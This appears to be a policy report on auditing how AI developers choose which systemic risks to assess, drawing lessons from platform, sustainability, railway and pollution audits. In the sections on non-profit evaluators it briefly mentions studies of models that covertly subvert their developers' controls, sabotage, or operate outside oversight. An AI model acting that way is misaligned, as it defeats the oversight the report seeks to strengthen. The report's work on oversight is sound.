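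The refusals to give an opinion are harder to defend. The auditors argued that the Commission might hold important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds no basis for the practice in the DSA and points out that FTI managed without it. As a result, auditors gave no opinion on some of the platforms whose risk assessments were most in doubt. A contract for an AI audit should therefore state that an investigation by the AI Office does not justify withholding a conclusion.

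Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* examined how platforms' risk assessments treated threats to elections and public debate, and found no substantive progress between 2024 and 2025. This is only one of the many subjects the assessments cover, and both organisations campaign on it, but a year of audits had evidently not led to much improvement there.

### What the Commission found

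In May 2026 the European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for failing to identify and assess its systemic risks diligently. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. The assessment seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal products, and it did not properly consider how Temu's recommendations and influencer programme could spread them.

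The Commission hired a testing organisation to buy goods from Temu anonymously. A very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys had parts that could choke a child or contained excessive levels of chemicals. The investigation also used data from customs and market surveillance authorities. The Commission did not mention an audit in its account of the evidence, and KPMG found that Temu had not published one by December 2025.

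Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, not its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*).

In July the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failures in both assessing and reducing risks. Among other faults, the company had not realistically assessed whether it had enough staff to review potentially illegal products, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026). AliExpress plans to appeal (DW, 2026).

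The Commission has also reached a preliminary finding against Meta over children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. It called Meta's assessment "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not adequately considered outside evidence of how many children use its services (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*). Meta can still contest this finding. In the first round, the auditors of both AliExpress and Facebook had declined to give an opinion on the companies' risk assessments.

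Clearer guidance may be making the audits more rigorous. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most platforms compare their own practices with them in their 2026 reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Snapchat added access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime to its list of risks. The Commission was already investigating Snapchat over criminal recruitment, so the guidelines may not fully explain the additions. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the site's reasons for refusing to verify every visitor's age and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some companies had not published their 2026 reports by the start of December.

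### Where the comparison with platforms fails

An auditor under the DSA starts from a list of risks that lawmakers wrote. Hacker and colleagues contrast this with the AI Act, which defines systemic risk in general terms. The DSA also doesn't require a risk to be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a platform can't exclude a harm on the grounds that weaker technology causes it too.

The difference affects which risks companies list. In its 2026 reports under the DSA, Google added risks concerning people who turn to AI when they have thoughts of suicide or self-harm and people who form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has no separate category for either.

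Auditors of AI developers also have different evidence to work with. Investigators can buy a charger and test it, but nobody can safely check a developer's list of risks by waiting for someone to build a weapon. Platforms assess services that millions of people already use, whereas AI developers have to do much of their assessment before releasing a model. Anonymous testing could still help with risks such as emotional dependence, where the product is on sale and testers can pose as vulnerable users.

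The two systems will soon overlap. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, after OpenAI declared 159.1 million users in the EU (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). OpenAI has to comply by the end of December. Under the audit rules, the first audit report should be complete about a year later.

That auditor will have to consider whether OpenAI appropriately identified the service's risks, including those to users' well-being. The audit will cover ChatGPT as a service under the DSA, but not how OpenAI selects systemic risks for the underlying model under the AI Act. It also will not cover products that other companies build on the same model, such as a talking toy.

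### Sustainability reporting

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 requires certain large companies to report on matters such as pollution, working conditions and corruption. A company reports in detail only on the topics that are "material", so it first has to decide which ones are. The directive requires an auditor to check the report with limited assurance, and this check expressly covers the process the company used to decide what to report.

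Companies apply a test called double materiality. A topic is material if the company has, or could have, a significant effect on people or the environment, or if the topic could significantly affect the company's finances. The company judges the severity of a harm by how grave and widespread it is and how hard it would be to put right. If the harm has not yet happened, the company also considers its likelihood. For possible human rights violations, severity takes precedence over likelihood.

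EFRAG, which advises the Commission on the reporting standards, published guidance in 2024 that divides the work into four steps. The company studies its business and the people it affects, lists its actual and potential impacts, risks and opportunities, decides which are material, and reports the results. A clothing company might list low wages at its suppliers, water pollution from dye works and the loss of wildlife habitats to cotton farming, then drop habitat loss because it buys little cotton.

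The EU's committee of audit regulators advises auditors, in non-binding guidelines, to understand this process and consider whether it meets the standards. French auditors give a separate conclusion on the process. Their reports typically describe how they looked at the company's identification of the people it affects, its list of impacts and its scoring.

There appears to be no public count of topics that auditors found missing. One would be difficult to make, because a company that adds a topic at its auditor's request before publication leaves no sign that it had been missing. The clearest official concern was that auditors were encouraging companies to do too much. When the Commission proposed simplifying the rules in February 2025, it wanted to reduce the risk that auditors would inadvertently push companies to report unnecessary information or spend excessive resources on deciding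 what was material. This concern about incentives doesn't show how often auditors had that effect, but it is the opposite of the problem with the platforms. An auditor who fears blame for an omission may prefer a long list, and an AI developer with 60 "systemic" risks might test none of them well.

The original standards also required a company to explain in detail why it had decided climate change was not material, but made the explanation optional for other topics, such as workers at its suppliers. An auditor could ask for the company's reasons for leaving out those topics, but readers of the report might never see them.

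The EU has since cut back the rules. An amendment in April 2025 gave companies that had not yet started reporting two more years. Another, in February 2026, limited the reporting requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover, and dropped the plan to move to reasonable assurance. Companies that remain covered must still apply double materiality and obtain limited assurance. EFRAG has also proposed letting companies use their business model to decide whether a topic is material when the answer is obvious, without scoring every possible impact.

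A materiality assessment determines what a company discloses, whereas AI risk selection can determine which risks a developer continues to work on. A clothing company that leaves water pollution out of its report may still treat its waste water, and environmental law may require it to. Sustainability auditors can compare a company with dozens of others in its industry, but AI auditors have only a handful of leading developers to compare, and these may all have overlooked the same risk.

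### Railway safety

EU Regulation 402/2013 governs how railway companies assess the risks of significant changes, such as a new signalling system. The company proposing the change defines the system and its boundaries, identifies the hazards, decides whether each risk is acceptable and shows that it has met the resulting safety requirements. An independent assessment body then examines the results and how the company applied this process.

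A competent team with wide-ranging expertise must systematically identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enter them in a "hazard record". For example, suppose a company replaces trackside signals with screens in the driver's cab. The team might record that a computer restart could erase a temporary speed limit, that a driver could misread the screen, and that glare could briefly hide it.

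The team may decide that the risk from glare is too small to need further analysis. But the glare stays in the hazard record, and the team must justify its decision so that the assessment body can examine it. The team must also take into account that all the risks it sets aside in this way, added together, should not exceed a defined share of the total risk.

The assessment body must understand the change thoroughly, assess the company's safety and quality processes unless someone has already certified them, and check how staff applied them. Its safety assessment report contains its plan, the scope and limits of its work, what it checked, any breaches of the regulation, its recommendations and its conclusions. The company decides how to act on the report, but it must justify and document any disagreement with it. The company must also declare in writing that it has controlled all identified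 hazards to an acceptable level.

In most cases, a national accreditation body vets the assessors against ISO/IEC 17020, an international standard for organisations that carry out inspections. A country can instead use a separate recognition procedure or let its railway safety authority do the assessments. Assessors must be competent in risk management, in safety and quality systems, and in the part of the railway concerned, so expertise in brakes doesn't qualify someone to assess signalling.

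The system has a gap that resembles the problem with AI. Only "significant" changes need an outside assessor, and the company itself decides which changes are significant. It has to consider the worst credible consequence of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether staff can monitor and reverse it, and whether recent smaller changes add up to a large one. If it decides that a change isn't significant, it keeps a record of its reasons.

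The regulation does not require anyone to publish the assessment reports, so outsiders have little basis for judging how often assessors find that a hazard is missing. The argument for copying the railway method is based on its design rather than on proven results.

Railway engineers also have an easier task than AI developers. They can draw a boundary around a signalling system, compare it with one already in use and consult accident records going back to the nineteenth century. They also have a numerical target for some technical failures. A failure that could directly cause an accident with many deaths should happen less than once in a billion hours of operation. Nobody could set a comparable figure for manipulation by a chatbot, and an AI developer can't list everyone who will build its model into a product.

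### Features that made the checks informative or empty

The platform audits were weakest when the company supplied both the standard and the evidence. EY could confirm that YouTube had applied its own scoring thresholds, but this did not show whether the thresholds were too high. The guidelines on minors gave auditors and companies a common standard that no platform had written. The AI Office could give auditors and AI developers a similar standard by issuing guidance on which harms a developer should presume to be systemic.

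Evidence from outside the company mattered at least as much. Temu's chargers would have failed testing even if its risk assessment had been flawless. Similarly, an auditor who reads only internal memos about companion apps could miss problems that testing would reveal, so the audit budget should include some independent testing.

The railway rules add a requirement to record each hazard the company sets aside and justify the decision. Developers could adopt this without waiting for a new law, and it would take little more work than keeping a spreadsheet. The railway rules' limit on the combined size of those hazards would be harder to copy, since few AI risks have been reliably quantified. But the Code sets no such limit, so a developer could drop 30 risks because each seems small, even if together they add up to a large one.

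## Who could carry out the audit

No single organisation appears to have all the skills needed to audit how a developer selects systemic risks. Accounting firms know how to audit, but their work on online platforms mostly covered only procedures. Non-profit evaluators understand AI models but specialise in a few dangers, and public bodies have legal powers but few staff. A team from several organisations could fill these gaps if one of them took responsibility for the whole list of risks.

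### The skills a team needs

The companion app example shows what each skill would contribute.

| Skill | How the team would use it |
|---|---|
| Audit method | Trace when emotional dependence disappeared from the drafts, and interview the people who removed it |
| AI evaluation | Test the claim that older models cause as much dependence as the new one |
| Knowledge of the harm | Judge whether the company understood the psychiatric research |
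| Risk management | Notice that nobody asked what would happen if the app shut down overnight |

The team would need a different expert on the harm for each type of risk. A virologist would review decisions about pathogens, a security researcher those about cyberattacks, and a human rights lawyer those about discrimination.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team should match the development team role for role. Otherwise, he told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, nobody can audit the work done in the missing role. That rule isn't enough for an audit of risk selection. If a developer employs no psychiatrists, an audit team built to match won't have any either, and both could miss a risk that a psychiatrist would notice.

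### Accounting, certification and consulting firms

Accounting firms have long sampled records and taken responsibility for written conclusions, but in the platform audits they rarely judged whether a company had overlooked a risk. An accountant can confirm that a company held a workshop on emotional dependence, but would need a psychiatrist's help to judge whether its conclusions were defensible.

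Certification firms have a similar weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand governance and evidence, but that neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who may do them. She welcomes a new joint service from the American accountants' body AICPA and the insurance start-up AIUC, which combines an examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. This combination of skills is promising, but testing agents differs from checking a developer's list of risks.

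The consulting firm Accenture is moving into the field on a much larger scale. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, which could help it spot risks that a laboratory team would miss, such as those from putting a model in a talking toy. However, the tasks announced so far are limited to testing models, assessing their alignment and checking their safeguards.

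### Non-profit evaluators

METR, which tests what advanced models can do, has one of the longest public records in this field. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments going back to GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. METR did not always see itself as an auditor. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

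METR's access has since grown. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff began working inside Anthropic in October 2026, with access similar to an employee's, and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face could bring a useful dissenting view, since it told the Code's drafters that most of the mandatory risks were unproven.

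OpenAI has chosen METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce for its own pilot, which OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November. Two of them have published their plans:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
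- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see selected evaluations, many transcripts and at least one internal model.

Transluce could find that OpenAI's tests overlook some kinds of deception or manipulation, but it has no stated role in examining which risks OpenAI decided to test for.

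Apollo Research's preferred method has a more basic limitation, because it depends on developers making safety claims. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims about models that covertly work against the developer. This is a good way to test a claim, but a developer that has dropped a risk may make no claim about it, which leaves the evaluator with nothing to disprove.

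The terms at OpenAI would also be too restrictive for an audit of risk selection, which depends on interviews and internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on an approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

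### The outside reviews that came closest

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) comes closest to an audit of a developer's reasoning about risk. In its February report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate scientific research and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low.

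METR saw an internal review of the report, some results of Anthropic's monitoring, and the questions from a staff survey. It could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. It agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. Its own conclusion relied heavily on other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field.

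The main problem was the survey, in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Five people at first chose a higher probability, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", but dropped that objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

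Two of METR's criticisms came close to addressing risk selection. One was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. METR pointed out that AI could also speed up progress dangerously if it did all the engineering and experiments while people still set the direction. Anthropic had therefore overlooked one way that a risk already on its list could arise.

METR also questioned Anthropic's scoping decision to use AI research as an early indicator of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought the decision was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Although METR is a very capable evaluator, it did not investigate further because it lacked expertise in areas such as weapons and cybersecurity.

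METR's review did not cover whether Anthropic had chosen the right risks. METR examined one section and did not look at the two on chemical and biological weapons.

In November, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report with much greater access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also published a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

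METR's other reviews also started from a particular risk. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the danger that a model would act against its developer or users. For each, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might operate outside their developers' control.

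The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Reviewers of the whole report could have asked why it focused on autonomy, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons.

Outside reviews of whether developers follow their safety frameworks are even harder to find. In December 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* found little evidence that outside assurance covered either such compliance or company governance, and no developer appears to have published a full review of this kind since.

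### New audit bodies

Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as more like an action-oriented think tank than an auditor. AVERI plans some pilot audits to show that the work is possible and hopes that others will then do it on a larger scale. A pilot audit of how developers select risks would fit that plan well.

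The independent verification organisations planned in some US states have no track record, because the states have not yet settled the standards or licensing for them.

### Public bodies

Government institutes have experience testing models, but their main weakness as auditors of risk selection is that this work differs from examining a company's decisions. They may also have a narrow remit. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Such a body could competently review a decision to drop a cyber risk, but would be a poor choice to review one about discrimination.

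The AI Office has the broadest legal powers but few staff. It also enforces the rules, so a developer's employees may speak less freely to its officials than to an auditor who can't fine their company. The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts could help the Office decide whether a risk the developer dropped deserves investigation, but the panel can only advise and is too new to have much of a record.

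### Academics and campaigners

Academic and civil-society groups, including Coggins and colleagues and researchers at SaferAI, have come closest to criticising developers' lists of risks directly. These groups can also draw on expertise that most evaluators lack, such as child psychology or discrimination law.

Their main weakness is access, because they work almost entirely from published documents. Campaigners may also want a particular risk on every list. They would be most useful as members of an audit team or as authors of one of the separate lists that the auditor compares with the developer's.

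### The company's own internal auditors

Internal auditors could support an outside audit because they have easier access to records. They could check a few exclusions each quarter, confirm that the company has fixed the faults an outside auditor found, and make sure that staff keep early drafts of the candidate list.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* considers staffing the function with employees, an outside firm, or an in-house chief audit executive who brings in specialists. The third option seems best for auditing risk selection, because few companies need specialists such as epidemiologists in their audit department full-time. Governance reviews also cost less than model tests and stay valid longer, since decision-making procedures change less often than models.

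Internal auditors can't replace outsiders, partly because the company employs them and partly because they usually set their priorities according to the company's own assessment of its risks. If nobody in the company has thought of a risk such as emotional dependence, it may be missing from both the list of systemic risks and the audit plan.

### What accreditation shows

Accreditation means that a recognised body, usually a national one such as the UK Accreditation Service, has checked an assessor's competence and impartiality against a standard. Three standards are relevant:

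- **ISO/IEC 17020** is for organisations that carry out inspections, including inspections of processes. Inspectors can use professional judgement to decide whether something meets a general requirement, which suits a question such as whether a company had reasonable grounds to drop a risk.
- **ISO/IEC 17021-1** is for organisations that audit and certify management systems.
- **ISO/IEC 42006**, published in 2025, adds requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001, including what their auditors must know about AI.

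An accredited firm should have sound procedures for choosing qualified staff, handling complaints and protecting its judgements from outside pressure. Accreditation applies only to a stated type of work, though. A firm that meets ISO/IEC 42006 has shown that it can judge whether a company manages AI in an orderly way, but not that its auditors would notice a missing mental-health risk or understand the evidence about it.

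An accreditation scheme for AI auditors could require competence in each type of harm, much as the European railway rules require it for each part of the railway. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar scheme, with several tiers of certification and endorsements for specialities. An endorsement in biosecurity, for instance, would not entitle a firm to judge a developer's decision to exclude discrimination from its systemic risks. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

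### One firm or several, private or public

The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to bring in several evaluation organisations, each with deep expertise in a different area of risk. Brundage and colleagues likewise suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when they lack a skill. A mixed team would also be less likely to share one set of assumptions. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid particular attention to catastrophic risks from AI. A team drawn only from that movement might be slower to question a list of risks that contains only catastrophes, though such ties don't make an evaluator's findings wrong.

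Several organisations are harder to coordinate than one, and each needs access to confidential records. Each may also examine only its own speciality, so that nobody examines the list of risks as a whole. A developer could hire excellent evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and alignment and still have no one who considers emotional dependence. The contract should make one lead auditor responsible for the complete list, with the authority to bring in any specialist needed.

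A public auditor could compare every developer's list of candidate risks and notice when one company had seriously considered a risk that the others had never discussed. A private auditor usually couldn't use one client's confidential list to question another. The AI Office could still make these comparisons without doing the audits itself if private teams examined each developer every year and sent it their full reports.

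### Whether there are enough experts

Nobody appears to have counted the people qualified to carry out these audits, but there are signs of a shortage. The new teams at Anthropic and OpenAI have about six people each where the numbers are public. The same organisations also appear repeatedly. METR, for example, works with both companies and says it also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. Demand is about to rise because the six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of December. Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the field's most urgent challenges.

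The shortage is probably worst among people who can test the most advanced models. An audit of risk selection needs fewer such people than other AI audits do, because it relies more on records, interviews and experts on particular harms. Psychiatrists, epidemiologists and human rights lawyers are not rare, although few have examined an AI developer.

The total work may also be manageable. If ten developers each needed a team of eight for two months a year, the audits would take 160 months of work, or about 13 full-time jobs. Many more than 13 people would have to share that work, because no one could cover every speciality and several developers might want their audits at the same time.

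## How to keep auditors independent of the developers they examine

The best evidence favours having someone other than the audited company choose and pay the auditor. When researchers did this for polluting factories in India, while also paying auditors more and re-checking their work, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. No AI developer appears to have such an arrangement. The companies in the White House accord are choosing their own auditors, and the accord doesn't define independence or set out how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai points out.

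### How an auditor can come to want a short list

A developer saves time and money when its list of systemic risks is short. An auditor can come to share the developer's interest in a short list, even though the auditor gains nothing directly from it.

The most obvious threat to an auditor's independence is the fee. A developer that dislikes an audit can hire someone else next year, so an auditor might go easy on the developer even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues report that AI assessment organisations are funded mainly by philanthropy and payments from AI companies. There appears to be no public case of an AI developer dropping an auditor over a finding, but there have been too few audits for that to be reassuring. The online platform X replaced the firm that had criticised its risk assessment most severely, though possibly for other reasons.

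An auditor may also hope to sell the developer more lucrative services. If a consulting firm earned $1 million from an audit and $30 million from other work for the same developer, its partners would hesitate to report that the developer had ignored the risk of emotional dependence. Accenture, for example, would have a lot to lose if its evaluation partnership with Anthropic broke down, though this doesn't show that its evaluators will be lenient.

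Non-profits that take no fees still need access to models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely on a developer's goodwill may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access to its next model. Evaluators also depend on developers for computing power, because large tests are expensive and the European Commission's Code expects developers to give outside evaluators an adequate computing budget. METR criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, yet had much greater access when it reviewed the August one. But METR is unusually well known, and a newer evaluator might be more cautious.

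People also move between developers and the organisations that scrutinise them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, names 18 writers and advisers. According to its affiliation notes, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, two at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, and one in a California state office. The adviser now at OpenAI, Dean Ball, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage. These moves don't show that either document is biased, but they do show how small the pool of experts is. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to avoid criticising it now. Many experts also own shares in AI companies.

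Auditors can also end up reviewing their own work. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps to design a developer's controls and then assesses them. In a milder case, OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise drafts of the risk assessment for its gpt-oss model and recommend changes. Anyone whose recommendations OpenAI adopted would be a poor choice to audit the final assessment.

An auditor of risk selection can end up reviewing its own work even if it never does any consulting. Suppose it tells a developer to add emotional dependence to its list of systemic risks, and the developer does. The next year, the auditor reviews a list that it partly wrote, and it may be slow to notice that its earlier search missed another risk.

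The hardest conflict to detect arises when auditors share a developer's assumptions about which risks matter, even if they have no financial or contractual ties to it. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments using confidential information focus mostly on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. Developers' own lists concentrate on much the same risks. An auditor who has spent ten years studying pathogens may sincerely believe that companion apps are a minor issue, and a financial disclosure form would not reveal that belief.

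### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney smoke. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report.

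Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed about half of the factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
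- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per factory (about $900), which covered the cost of a proper audit with a small profit. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 rupees, often too little to pay for the measurements.
- Technical staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the re-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

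Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the re-checkers to factories under the old rules without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the re-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the readings just below the limit, where a factory would look compliant but not suspiciously clean. In the re-checks, 19% of readings fell in that range.

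Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from recruiting better firms. Some cheating continued, though. Auditors reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of the re-checks fell in that range.

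The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at those in the comparison group. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Part of this gap came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

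Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. They can't say which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system received all of the changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its introduction. They also warn that the effects might fade over a longer period, for example if re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

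### Evidence from factory inspections

The Gujarat auditors were small firms in a market where a factory could buy a favourable report for as little as $200. Leading AI evaluators have reputations to protect, so a study of a large international audit firm may be a closer comparison.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one of the world's largest inspection firms. Inspectors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the inspection than when the brand buying its goods paid. They also recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had inspected the same factory before.

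These effects are modest. An average inspection found 6.5 violations, and a change of payer corresponded to a difference of about half a violation. Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory over time, which rules out many alternative explanations, but nobody assigned the payer at random. They also counted the violations that inspectors recorded and had no independent measure of how many existed.

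Other features of the teams mattered about as much. Mixed teams of men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and inspectors with more audit training also found more. This is some evidence that a varied, well-trained team will miss less, although finding a locked fire exit is very different from finding a risk that nobody has thought of.

### What carries over when nobody can measure the right answer

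The re-checks in Gujarat worked because two people could measure the same chimney and compare the numbers. No instrument can measure whether emotional dependence belongs on a developer's list of systemic risks, so if a second team reviewed the list and disagreed with the first, either team could be right.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a pool stops a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, even when the audit question has no measurable answer. These parts of the reform should therefore carry over best to AI audits, though no experiment has shown how large the benefit would be.

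Re-checks would partly carry over to these audits. If a developer had dropped 33 risks, a second team could pick seven at random and review the same records. It could find out whether the usage figures in the audit report were accurate, whether a comparison with older models took place, and whether the auditor had interviewed the people it claimed to have. Errors in these facts would expose careless or dishonest work. Differences of judgement between the teams would be harder to interpret but still worth publishing.

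An oversight body could also test auditors on cases where it already knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. The body might similarly give auditors a practice file in which a fictional developer had dropped a serious risk for a bad reason. This would test skill more than honesty, because auditors risk no fee by criticizing a fictional developer. Planting the same fault in a real file would test honesty better, but the developer would have to cooperate and might warn the auditor.

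The accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat should probably not be carried over to AI audits. Auditors paid for each missing risk they found would pad their reports with implausible ones. If they were instead paid for agreeing with the re-checkers, they would learn to give the conventional answer, when the problem with the developer's list may be that it is too conventional.

The pollution results also suggest that honest reports change behaviour mainly when a regulator acts on them. An honest audit of an AI developer may therefore have little effect if the regulator never receives it.

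### What European rules mean by "independent"

The European Commission's Code defines an "independent external" person or organisation as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. That person or organisation must also reach conclusions free from the developer's control, which contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies help to ensure.

The definition covers money and control but leaves the details open. For example, the Code sets no threshold for how much income from one developer makes an evaluator dependent on it. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from OpenAI would clearly be dependent, and one that earned 2% probably would not. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, concerns typically arise when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees.

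Those thresholds would be hard to meet in AI. With a limit of 15%, a firm whose only work was auditing AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that its systemic-risk obligations would apply to only five to 15 developers, so the market would have room for at most two such firms. Auditors could stay below the limit by also working for smaller AI companies or in other industries. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold.

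"Operational dependence" is just as unclear. A strict reading would disqualify every evaluator, because they all rely on the developer for access to unreleased models. A looser reading would allow that reliance but might not account for the pressure it creates. The definition also has no cooling-off period for staff and doesn't cover auditors who share the developer's view of which harms matter.

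Article 37(3) of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets more specific rules for auditors of online platforms. An auditor must promise not to sell the platform certain other services for 12 months after the audit. It also can't have audited the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or accept a fee that depends on the result.

While the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021), a campaign group, asked for auditing and consulting to be kept separate. It feared that firms would give platforms good reports to protect their consulting contracts. The final law limits that temptation but still lets each platform choose and pay its auditor. Platforms also check their auditors' independence, following steps set by the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *DSA, the Commission adopts a delegated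 act to specify steps*.

These rules applied to the platform audits that rarely questioned a company's list of risks. The audits might have been worse without them, but an auditor can satisfy every condition in Article 37(3) and still avoid the difficult questions.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company. They don't recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The weaknesses in this table are inferences about how each alternative would affect an audit of risk selection.

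| Who would pay | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They have little reason to look for harms they don't insure, such as damage to elections |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't reward or punish the auditor | The regulator could favour auditors who share its priorities |
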